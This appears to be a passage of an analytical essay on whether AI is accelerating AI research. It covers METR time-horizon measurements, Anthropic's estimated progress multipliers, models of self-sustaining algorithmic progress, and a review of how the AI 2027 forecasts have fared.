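METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or roughly 3x a year, and perhaps faster since 2024. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the recent pace at about 10x a year. It predicted that growth would slow again once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of compute spending, so it too explained the faster growth without relying on AI doing research.

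To estimate a horizon, METR times skilled people on each task, fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works badly when a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, because there are too few failures to locate the crossing. Only 31 of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) used from January took people eight hours or more.

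Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. Choices in the analysis also affect estimates more when models are near the limit of what the tests can measure. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

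The effect of 50% faster algorithmic progress would be small compared with these errors. Overall progress would speed up by about 27%, so horizons that had doubled every four months would double in just over three. After a year they would be 14 times as long instead of 8 times. That is a 1.75-fold difference, whereas the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the much longer tasks that METR added in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. That is 10x a year, the same pace as in January. The tasks behind the two estimates differ, so the comparison is only rough, but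 it gives no sign that growth sped up during 2026.

The new tests also include work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a week on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can choose a good research direction.

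### What else grew

Neither trend isolates AI's contribution, because laboratories also hired more people and bought more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew 2x to 3x a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3x a year. They measure the growth of research effort as

g_R = sum of (share of spending × growth rate) over all inputs

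Suppose 40% of research spending goes to staff and 60% to experiment compute. If staff numbers grow 2.5x a year and experiment compute grows 3.3x, research effort grows about 3x a year even with AI doing none of the work.

Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at almost the same pace before and after GPT-5. If these growth rates are right, a unit of research effort produced about a third as much progress as a year earlier. This may be because the easier improvements were running out, or because larger models made each useful experiment more expensive.

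A multiplier of 1.5 is modest compared with growth on this scale. If progress is proportional to effort, it equals about four and a half months of ordinary growth in staff and chips. AI could have reached this multiplier during 2026 and left the trend steady by offsetting part of the rising difficulty of research. The trend would also be steady if AI had no effect and new staff and chips offset all of the rising difficulty. A steady trend therefore does not show whether AI has reached a multiplier of 1.5. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress makes the two cases even harder to tell apart.

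### Discoveries in public projects

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, published in August 2026, uses records of public discoveries rather than capability tests to look for a change in pace around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

The clearest speedup was in finding security flaws. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the increase may be due to how much money people spent searching.

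Mathematics probably sped up too, but METR found this harder to measure. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems, and mathematicians resolved just under two a year from 2019 to 2025. By August 2026, people and AI systems had resolved two more and half of a third, although Green had not yet marked them as solved. Monthly combinatorics submissions to the preprint site arXiv roughly doubled between January and July, but the number of papers is a poor measure of discovery. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026), based mostly on papers up to 2025, found no increase in figures, tables or theorems per paper, and no fall in the rate of errors in proofs.

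METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven optimisation series, which are closer to the work of improving algorithms:

| Series | What contributors improve | Recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model | Regular gains since September 2025, with five contributions by AI |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Time to train an image classifier | AI set the latest accepted record, about 23% faster |
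| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program | About 50 Elo (rating) points a year since 2013, none attributed to AI |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial solver | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a public set of problems | Largest waves in late 2019 and early 2020 |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed Wikipedia file | No new record since October 2023 |
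| Matrix multiplication | Proven bound on how the work grows with size | Exponent fell from 2.3737 to 2.3713 after 2010 |

Gurobi and MIPLIB both concern mixed-integer programming, which means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers.

METR finds the result somewhat puzzling, because other researchers had reported in January that a simple, cheap AI method improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried. But several of the series could hardly have shown an acceleration in 2026, because the latest Gurobi release in the data is from 2025, the last improvement to the matrix exponent came in 2024, and very few people seem to win the Hutter Prize, whether or not they use AI.

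Stockfish is a better test, because every development version plays 20,000 games against the same opponent on the same hardware. Stockfish would gain about 29 points in seven months at its usual pace, and about 44 at 1.5 times that pace. METR saw no sign of acceleration in Stockfish's progress. The nanoGPT series is closest to AI research but harder to interpret. Progress was slow in early 2025 and regular from September, and METR thinks contributors may have used AI without mentioning it.

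METR also looked for changes in slope comparable to those in security and mathematics, and many of the security series more than doubled. It could easily have missed a rise of fifty percent in an irregular series. The study is decent evidence that AI had not transformed public optimisation work by August 2026, but it is weak evidence against a multiplier of 1.5 inside companies that spend far more on AI and keep their best methods secret.

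### Anthropic's test of a doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. A company could have a progress multiplier of 1.5 and still fall well short of that threshold, which covers all progress, not just algorithms. A multiplier of 1.5 would raise the overall pace to only about 1.27 times what it would otherwise be. Doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve about 2.8 times as fast.

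In spring 2026, around the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic thought it was far from the threshold. It estimated that reaching the threshold would take about ten times the productivity gain its staff reported. By autumn its estimates of the acceleration were much higher. The estimate was 1.5x or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as thezvi reports, and 1.7x in the card for Haiku 5.5.

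METR's review, published in November, estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5x to 2.8x, according to The Indian Express. This is higher than the Haiku card's estimate because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Allowing for other sources of error, METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, Infobae reports. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, and it attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it stresses how uncertain that share is.

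These numbers allow a rough estimate of the multiplier. Suppose that before October 2025, algorithms supplied 55 of every 100 units of progress and larger training runs supplied 45. At 1.9 times that pace, the total over the same period is 190. If training runs still supply 45, algorithms supply 145. If AI caused 80% of the extra 90 units, algorithms would have supplied 73 without it, so the multiplier is 145/73, or about 2. With the same assumptions, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace gives multipliers from 1.4 to 2.7. At 1.9 times the pace, the multiplier would be 1.5 if AI caused only 54% of the extra units.

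This is the strongest evidence so far that at least one company has passed 1.5, but Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking most of it. The index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, and performance on these may have improved more than on other tasks. METR also warns that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

People close to the review disagree about whether Anthropic has reached its threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks it probably has, in a comment that thezvi quotes. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions, but in a statement carried by ETV Bharat he wrote that AI is speeding up research and "it’s hard to say exactly how much". METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating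 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The interval of 1.5x to 2.8x includes values below and above a doubling, and AI accounts for only part of the total.

### Catching up with the leaders

Another explanation for part of the speed-up is that Anthropic was behind its rivals and caught up. Epoch AI's public scores support this. The table compares several Claude models with the trend line for the best model from any company:

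| Model | Release | Score | Distance from trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.9 | −5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | −2.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | −2.1 |

Anthropic lost ground during 2025, which fits METR's concern about a slow baseline. Its best score rose by 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 to Sonnet 4.5, then by about 22 points a year from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5. That 1.7x speed-up is close to the figure in the Haiku card, but it falls to 1.4x if the second period ends with Opus 5 instead of Fable 5. If Anthropic had stayed as far behind the line as it was in September 2025, its pace would have risen by only about 10%.

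AI may have helped Anthropic catch up. But reaching a level that a rival has already shown to be possible is usually easier, and OpenAI's researchers also had good coding agents without the overall trend becoming much steeper. Todd suggested in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos's result might be due to an unusually large increase in training compute. With Anthropic's compute data, METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, so that explanation now looks weak for the year as a whole.

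The public scores do not include Anthropic's newest internal models, which finished training between July and October. If these models are as far ahead as METR's estimate suggests, Anthropic has done more than catch up, and its next releases should score well above Epoch AI's line.

### Amodei and Naam

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that progress became drastically faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses data on how AI companies use their own models to reach a different conclusion. He accepts that Anthropic sped up but thinks much of this was catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

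Naam's main evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, which have published how often their agents succeed on real internal tasks of different lengths. He puts the 80% time horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long.

That gap is a good reason to doubt that agents can do a week of real research unaided, but it doesn't show that progress is slow. A horizon that was always 33 times shorter than the benchmark figure would still grow at the same rate. Naam's more relevant finding is that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

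Four months is a short period, though, and researchers choose which tasks to give their agents. As agents improve, researchers may give them vaguer and harder tasks that would take a person as long as the earlier ones. The success rate for tasks of a given length could then stay flat even though the agents had become much more useful.

Amodei's claim fits Anthropic's internal scores much better than the industry's public ones. Naam's data are a better guide to what agents can do in daily research, but they do not measure how fast algorithms improve. The dispute would be easier to settle if Anthropic published the same task data as OpenAI, as Naam urges.

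### The pauses of 2026

Safety incidents interrupted work at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, which makes that year's progress harder to interpret. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

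Losing two weeks of progress would lower the Epoch Capabilities Index by about half a point, which is too little to notice in a yearly trend. The loss matters more in short comparisons. Naam found slow growth at OpenAI from June to October, and two weeks is about an eighth of that period.

OpenAI's September pause also covered running its most capable models with tools, so staff may have temporarily lost the use of some of their best models. Their progress multiplier would then have fallen even though the models were no less capable. Public scores also exclude models that a company trains but doesn't release, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned October release OpenAI shelved.

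All of these effects make progress in 2026 look slower than it could have been. Future trends may be even harder to interpret. In September, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to The Indian Express. If they do slow down, a flat trend in 2027 could result from that decision and would be weak evidence of how much AI can speed up research.

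## Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

When a laboratory finds better algorithms, it gets better AI assistants, which may speed up its research again. If this feedback is strong enough, progress would keep accelerating even if the laboratory never hired another researcher or bought another chip, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If the feedback is weaker, the laboratory still gets ahead of where it would have been, but its pace stops rising unless something else raises it. By their figures, a fifty percent speed-up needs less than a fifth of the feedback that self-sustaining acceleration needs.

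### New ideas get harder to find

Economic models of this loop usually start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

growth rate of A = θ · I^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, in this case the efficiency of AI algorithms, I is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes the effect of more people working at the same time. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the pace. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate.

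The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. If effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at r times that rate, so researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of effort.

Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues applied the model to the US economy in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020). In their data for 1948 to 2014, which Erdil and colleagues reanalysed, productivity grew 1.41% a year and research effort 5.15%, which gives a return of about 0.27. Bloom's own central estimate was 0.32. At those growth rates, research effort grew more than 25-fold over the period, while productivity grew about 2.5-fold. Bloom and his colleagues found a similar pattern in fields such as farming and semiconductors.

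The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests, because effort and productivity both rose so steadily that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating the exponents λ and β. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. It is fairly safe to assume that research causes progress in an AI laboratory, but effort and efficiency have both grown steadily there too, so λ and β are just as hard to separate.

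In the model, a one-time increase in effort raises the pace only temporarily. Suppose algorithms improve 3x a year because effort grows 3x a year, and λ and β are both 1. AI then makes effort 50% higher than it would otherwise have been, and keeps it 50% higher from then on. Algorithms at first improve 50% faster than before, but only 24% faster after six months and 12.5% faster after a year. The laboratory's lead over its old path eventually levels off at about four and a half months.

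The progress multiplier stays at 1.5 throughout this example, because a laboratory with the same algorithms but no AI help would also have slowed down.

AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace. If AI raised effort by half every year, on top of 3x annual growth from other sources, effort would grow 4.5x a year. Algorithms would eventually improve 4.5x a year too, which is 37% faster in log terms than 3x a year.

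### When better algorithms supply the researchers

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the loop with a simple example in which AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, algorithms are twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers.

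Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how much work the later doublings take. If the second takes six papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second takes three papers and the third takes 4.5, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up without limit. Efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so this second example cannot hold for long. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, that is, if the return to research is above 1.

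That condition applies once AI does all the research. Today people still do much of it, so better algorithms increase research effort only to the extent that they make AI more useful to those people.

### Cunningham's three factors

Cunningham and colleagues therefore divide the loop into three steps. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if

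(return to research) × (rise in effort per ECI point) × (ECI points from better algorithms) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The last factor is the number of ECI points a model gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient (a rise of one in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency).

For the return to research they use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3x a year. For the last factor they use 6.5, the number of points ECI scores rise for each unit increase in the logarithm of training compute. This assumes that doubling the efficiency of algorithms helps a model as much as doubling its compute. The remaining factor must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

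At that threshold, the loop is just strong enough to sustain itself. Making algorithms 1% more efficient raises the ECI by 0.065 points. At 15% per point, this increases research effort by about 1%, which, with a return of 1, is enough to make algorithms another 1% more efficient. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to increase Anthropic's research effort by 15%.

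Nobody has measured the increase, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a 4x gain. Spread over 16 points, that gain is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point.

Even 9% is below the threshold, and it is probably much too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x figure is very likely an overestimate. It also measures only the output of people, who are one part of research effort. Under Greenblatt's rule for a laboratory with fixed experiment compute, a 4x researcher uplift makes progress 2.1x faster, which would be less than 5% per point.

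The disputed rate of algorithmic progress cancels out of the 15% threshold. Multiplying the first and last factors gives the number of ECI points that better algorithms add each year, divided by the yearly growth of effort. With the values above, better algorithms add about 7 points a year, roughly half of the recent total of 15. If they added all 15, the threshold would fall to about 7%. The 9% estimate would then be above the threshold, but an estimate corrected for the role of compute would still be below it.

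### What a fifty percent speed-up requires

The ECI has recently risen by about 15 points a year. For research effort to rise by half in a year, each point has to add only 2.7% (ln 1.5 / 15). This calculation uses Cunningham's quantities but is not a result from the paper. The next table extends it to other values. Its last column multiplies the rise per point by 6.5, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

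| Rise in effort per ECI point | Effort after 15 points | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 1.5x | 0.2 |
| 5% | 2.1x | 0.3 |
| 8.7% (from the 4x survey answer) | 3.7x | 0.6 |
| 15.4% (the threshold) | 10x | 1.0 |

Self-sustaining acceleration at the present pace would thus require AI to increase research effort about tenfold in a year.

Algorithmic progress may speed up by less than effort increases, partly because some work is duplicated. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier estimates that found a fairly strong duplication effect. If λ is 0.7, raising effort by half makes progress only 1.33 times as fast. A multiplier of 1.5 would then require 1.8 times the effort, or 3.9% per point, which is still only a quarter of the threshold. Improvements also become harder to find, so the observed pace falls back even if the multiplier doesn't.

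A company could therefore have a multiplier of 1.5, or even 2, without being close to an explosion. If AI had doubled Anthropic's research effort over those 16 ECI points, that effort would have risen by only 4.3% per point.

### Why the loop may be getting stronger

The effect of each point is probably growing, but an average over 16 points hides any such change. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Early models could barely write a working program, so making them somewhat better saved little time.

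Anthropic's polls of its staff also suggest a recent rise. Reported productivity doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and October's best internal model. If that doubling was real and applied to the company's whole research effort, the loop would have reached the threshold as long as the newer model scored no more than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. It is doubtful that the doubling was real, because staff probably exaggerate more as AI improves. It is also doubtful that it applied to the whole research effort, because experiments did not speed up along with the staff.

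Spending gives another way to estimate the strength of the loop, one that doesn't rely on self-reported productivity. Cunningham and colleagues treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of AI workers. Older estimates imply that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI.

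By this method, a laboratory would have to spend between 9% and 18% of its research budget on running AI to reach 2.7% per point, and at least half of the budget to reach the 15% threshold. No company publishes this share, but it is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. They also warn that the estimates behind the 15% to 30% range are out of date and combine two studies of different tasks and models.

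### Why it may stall

The same calculation shows how experiments could limit the feedback loop. If experiments always take 60% of the research budget, running AI can take at most 40%, even after AI has replaced every researcher. Each ECI point would then add at most 12% to research effort, just below the threshold. The inputs are too rough to justify much confidence in such a small margin.

AI may also improve some parts of model training much more than others. If AI improves only a process that uses half of the compute, Amdahl's law keeps the total gain below 2x. Some parts are close to a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows when the easy part no longer matters.

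Another possibility is that better algorithms need ever more chips to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest past gains grew with scale. If that is true of future discoveries, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would benefit less and less from them. But laboratories may have found such algorithms because they were buying more chips every year and looking for ways to use them. With a fixed supply, they could look for methods that work well in small training runs, as university researchers already do.

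Long training runs are another limit. Eth and Davidson answer that a laboratory could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten them. If training became 30 times as efficient, the laboratory could finish a run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to improve the model. They think training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

### Estimates of the return to research

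Whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation depends mainly on whether the return to research is above 1. Forethought collected estimates from several kinds of software, most of them made by Epoch AI:

| Field | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 |
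| Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is especially rough. It comes from dividing a typical 28% yearly improvement in algorithms by 7% growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

Eth and Davidson then adjust these estimates by judgement. They first raise them to a range of 1 to 4, because most leave out post-training and new abilities. They lower this range to between 0.5 and 2, because the past gains came while computing power was growing quickly, and an explosion driven by software alone would lack that growth. On a log scale, 1 is the midpoint of the final range, so their evidence doesn't favour either outcome.

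Later estimates are slightly higher. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that puts the return between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. For two of the three, the 90% interval includes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who publish papers, so they may credit researchers with gains that came from more chips.

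Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, these returns would make algorithmic efficiency double in 4.5 months at first. Each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and after about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

That calculation uses an average λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Most economists expect it to less than double the speed, because researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same return, the tenfold increase would take about two years. The conclusion that progress would accelerate doesn't change, but how quickly depends on λ, which the data can barely identify.

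*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* splits the return into two parts, which must both be above 1 for the speed-up to feed on itself. The first concerns how efficiently a laboratory can run AI on tasks it can already do. Without enough progress in efficiency, a fixed supply of chips must cover more and more tasks, doing less on each. The second concerns how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks, which would otherwise slow the research.

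The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate for taking over tasks is much higher, at 3.45, but it relies on stronger assumptions. METR's test tasks must be representative of research tasks in length, and a model must be able to do every task shorter than its time horizon. Each doubling of the horizon would then automate about 60% of the remaining human work. The NeurIPS test is a reason to doubt the higher estimate, since the agents there failed because of poor judgement, not because the work was long.

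Both parts were above 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs across their plausible ranges. The paper warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker part in 80% of the simulations, so the cost of AI labour may be a more serious constraint than how smart the AI is.

### Where researchers stand

The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They agree that an explosion driven by software alone is possible and consistent with the evidence, but that AI's productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start one. They think newer systems are probably approaching that level. They describe the evidence on compute as mixed and say that direct evidence on slow processes, such as long training runs, is lacking.

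The paper is a joint position, not a survey, so people who consider the idea far-fetched are unlikely to have signed it. Eth and Davidson are among its authors, and its judgement of present gains cites the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. It therefore adds little evidence independent of their work.

Forecasts of whether automating AI research would accelerate AI progress depend on which feedback effects they include. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that better software alone would sustain acceleration, a 65% chance that better chip designs alone would, and an 80% chance that producing more chips alone would. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes the wider economy, where higher output pays for more research and equipment. In its simulation,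 growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

These models may overestimate what a huge number of AI researchers could do at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers limits on how much research can be done in parallel. Some problems can't be solved until earlier ones are, so a million researchers cannot always solve them faster than a thousand. Such limits matter greatly for an explosion, in which research effort grows a hundredfold or more, but much less for a laboratory that wants its present staff to get 50% more work done.

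## Forecasts of the speed-up and how they have fared

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* had to put numbers on this loop before METR had published its first trial and before coding agents were in wide use. They assumed that AI was already making algorithmic progress 13% faster when the scenario came out in April 2025, and that the gain would grow:

| Date | Progress multiplier in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
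| December 2024 | 1.05 |
| April 2025 | 1.13 |
| August 2025 | 1.21 |
| December 2025 | 1.30 |
| Early 2026 | 1.5 |
| End of 2026 | 1.9 |

Up to December 2025, the multiplier rises by about 7% every four months. At that pace, it would have reached 1.5, a fifty percent speed-up, in August 2026. The scenario reaches 1.5 several months earlier, so it assumes a faster rise after December 2025 than in the year before.

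### Where the numbers came from

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team asked a few current and former researchers at leading AI companies how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress. The answers were 1.05–1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2. The team thought these estimates were probably too high. Judging by their other answers, at least two respondents had not distinguished the speed-up in overall progress from the speed-up in each researcher's work, which is usually larger.

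The median survey answer was 1.2, with most answers dating from November 2024, but the team's own scenario uses 1.05 for the following month. That removes almost three quarters of the gain in log terms. Even if every respondent had reported researcher uplift by mistake, Greenblatt's rule would give 1.1. Different baselines may explain some of the gap, because the survey's baseline excluded AI from after 2022, while the scenario's also included AI from 2023. One reader worried that such a large cut could hide a real signal. The forecasters replied that they had spent little time on these early values, had set them mostly independently of the survey and meant them as rough guesses.

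The team's technical papers also disagreed about how much progress faster work brings. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, suggested that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might make algorithms improve 15% faster. That implies a labour exponent of about 0.34, so researchers would need to be 3.2 times as productive to make progress 1.5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a staff working 30 times as fast to make progress 7 times as fast. That implies an exponent of 0.57, so doubling researchers' productivity would be enough.

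The evidence for that 7x was thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland relied mainly on a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median guess was that they would progress at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at leading companies depends more on compute, and extrapolated from there. If they had kept 60%, the exponent would have been nearly 0.8.

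They also used a survey in which five current or former employees of AI companies imagined having 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. When asked directly, the respondents expected progress to be about 5 times as fast on average. But when they estimated the separate causes of the speed-up, their estimates multiplied to about 14 times.

### Objections in 2025

One reader argued soon after publication that 1.13 was far too low and the true figure was around 2. The reader cited the faster growth of METR's time horizons since 2024, a researcher who claimed to get 2 to 10 times as much done, and the head of an 80-person engineering company who said engineering was no longer a bottleneck. The forecasters answered that reasoning models better explained METR's trend, and that a company's progress speeds up less than its researchers' work does. The reader mostly accepted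 this but still thought a value above 1.5 was plausible. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down, later provided evidence against both views, and stronger evidence against the reader's.

Another reader found Agent-1's abilities plausible for early 2026 but doubted that they would triple AI companies' revenue or make algorithms improve 50% faster. The reader seems to have been wrong about revenue, which has grown faster than the scenario predicted, but the doubt about research was better founded, at least for early 2026. AI can evidently be worth a lot to customers before it makes research 50% faster.

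### Corrections to the model

Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation needed a multiplier for every point between 2025 and the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all of a company's coding much faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. They meant the excess over 1 to grow exponentially. Halfway between a multiplier of 1.1 and one of 8.5, the result should have been

1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^0.5 = 1.87

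Their code forgot to subtract the 1, so it calculated

1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^0.5 = 3.06

The error made the multiplier pass 1.5 at 15% of the way to a superhuman coder instead of 37%. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the error in December 2025 and estimated that it had moved their median date by about nine months. The team used this simulation mostly to check the scenario's figures rather than to produce them, but the error would have made an early multiplier of 1.5 look more reasonable than it was.

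The AI Futures Project published its replacement model the same month. With Lifland's settings, the arrival of a superhuman coder in the median case moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from modelling smaller speed-ups before AI can do all the coding, a change that includes the bug fix and the correction for diminishing returns. Another year came from counting experiment compute, which the old model had left out. The rest came from slower expected growth in staff and chips, and from new estimates of other inputs. The team said that better modelling changed its forecast more than new evidence did.

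Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their forecasts earlier in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The main reasons for the change were faster growth in METR's time horizons and the popularity of coding agents, neither of which measures the speed of research.

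### Grading the scenario

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the pace the project had predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but the research speed-up was well behind the prediction.

This was mainly because the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of the starting point. It had published *AI 2027* without knowing about METR's first trial, and it acknowledged in reply to a reader that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. Its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

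A low grade can therefore come from a wrong starting point as well as from slow growth. Suppose the true multiplier was 1.05 in April 2025 and 1.13 in December. It would have risen by 0.08, about half the predicted rise of 0.17. But the measured rise would be zero if the grader used the scenario's starting value of 1.13.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that reality was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the improvement may come from a change in grading, because the team dropped its old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks. One of these was a clear miss, since the team had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and the best model reached 74.5%.

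At 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, the multiplier of 1.5 it predicted for March 2026 would have arrived between April and August. That is probably too early, because the research speed-up again lagged far behind most of the other measures. The team now estimates this speed-up separately for public and internal models, with details in a spreadsheet. Its post cites a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI multiplies the labour of AI researchers by 1.7. Under Greenblatt's rule, that would make algorithms improve about 1.34 times as fast.

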